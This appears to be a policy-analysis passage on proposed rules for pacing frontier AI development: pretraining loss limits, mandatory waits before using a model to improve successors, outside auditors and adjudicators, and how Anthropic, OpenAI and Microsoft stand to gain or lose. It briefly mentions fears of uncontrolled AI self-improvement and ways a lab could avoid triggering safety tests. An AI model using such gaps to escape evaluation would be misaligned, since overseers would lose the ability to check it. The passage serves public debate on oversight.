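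A measure of AI's contribution to research is relevant to the fear of uncontrolled self-improvement, but it may trigger too late. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind METR's risk conclusions. Embedded auditors could see such findings, but the public would still depend on what the company lets the auditors publish.

A mandatory wait requires a definition of which models it covers, but not a measure of how dangerous they are. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait would add at most 12 per cent to that time, while 60 to 90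 days could add 50 to 75 per cent. The delay would be shorter if researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work and itself decides what belongs in those categories. Outsiders can't currently see whether the company is following its rule. The blog makes the same criticism of Anthropic's promise to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

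Loss could be a useful early part of Kaplan's combination. A company could use the forecast loss to decide when to arrange outside tests, then use the test results to decide whether to continue. The rule would also have to require tests after substantial reinforcement learning, even if the base model had not changed. Otherwise a company could turn a model like GPT-4o into one like o3 without triggering new tests.

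### What each company stands to gain

A loss limit would most disadvantage the company with the strongest base model, because it would have to wait while competitors caught up. If the limit were 0.70, Microsoft could still improve on its result of 0.819, while OpenAI would have less room. Microsoft therefore gives up less than OpenAI by supporting the publication of losses. OpenAI's smaller margin is also evidence against the idea that it designed the limit mainly to restrain weaker rivals. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its figures, as Pachocki acknowledges, but it proposed a measure that its own researchers have used for years and that does not limit reinforcement learning.

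Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the limit would restrict it more than OpenAI, because the companies' pretraining losses are not comparable. Anthropic maintains its preferred index itself and builds it mostly from its own tests, which gives it more control over the result. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, three days before OpenAI's proposal, so investors also have a direct interest in how quickly it can release new models.

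According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier did not describe the company's own plans for developing or releasing models. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also warned them that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. Its shares nevertheless rose about 7 per cent on the morning news of the delayed pretraining run appeared. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is not good evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

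Publishing the loss curve carried some risk for Anthropic. thezvi had expected securities law to keep the company quiet until 14 December, because publishing any figure missing from its prospectus could create legal problems. Kaplan published the curve ten days before that date. Some of the data he released support Pachocki's concern about rapid progress, so he did not select only facts that favoured Anthropic.

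The AI Futures Project does not sell a frontier model, but it has its own proposals for slowing development and ranks them above a loss limit. An outside adjudicator would therefore need to be independent of the companies and of the groups promoting particular rules. The adjudicator could ask each company to submit its base model and finished model for the same private tests, then publish how often loss and the other measures conflict.
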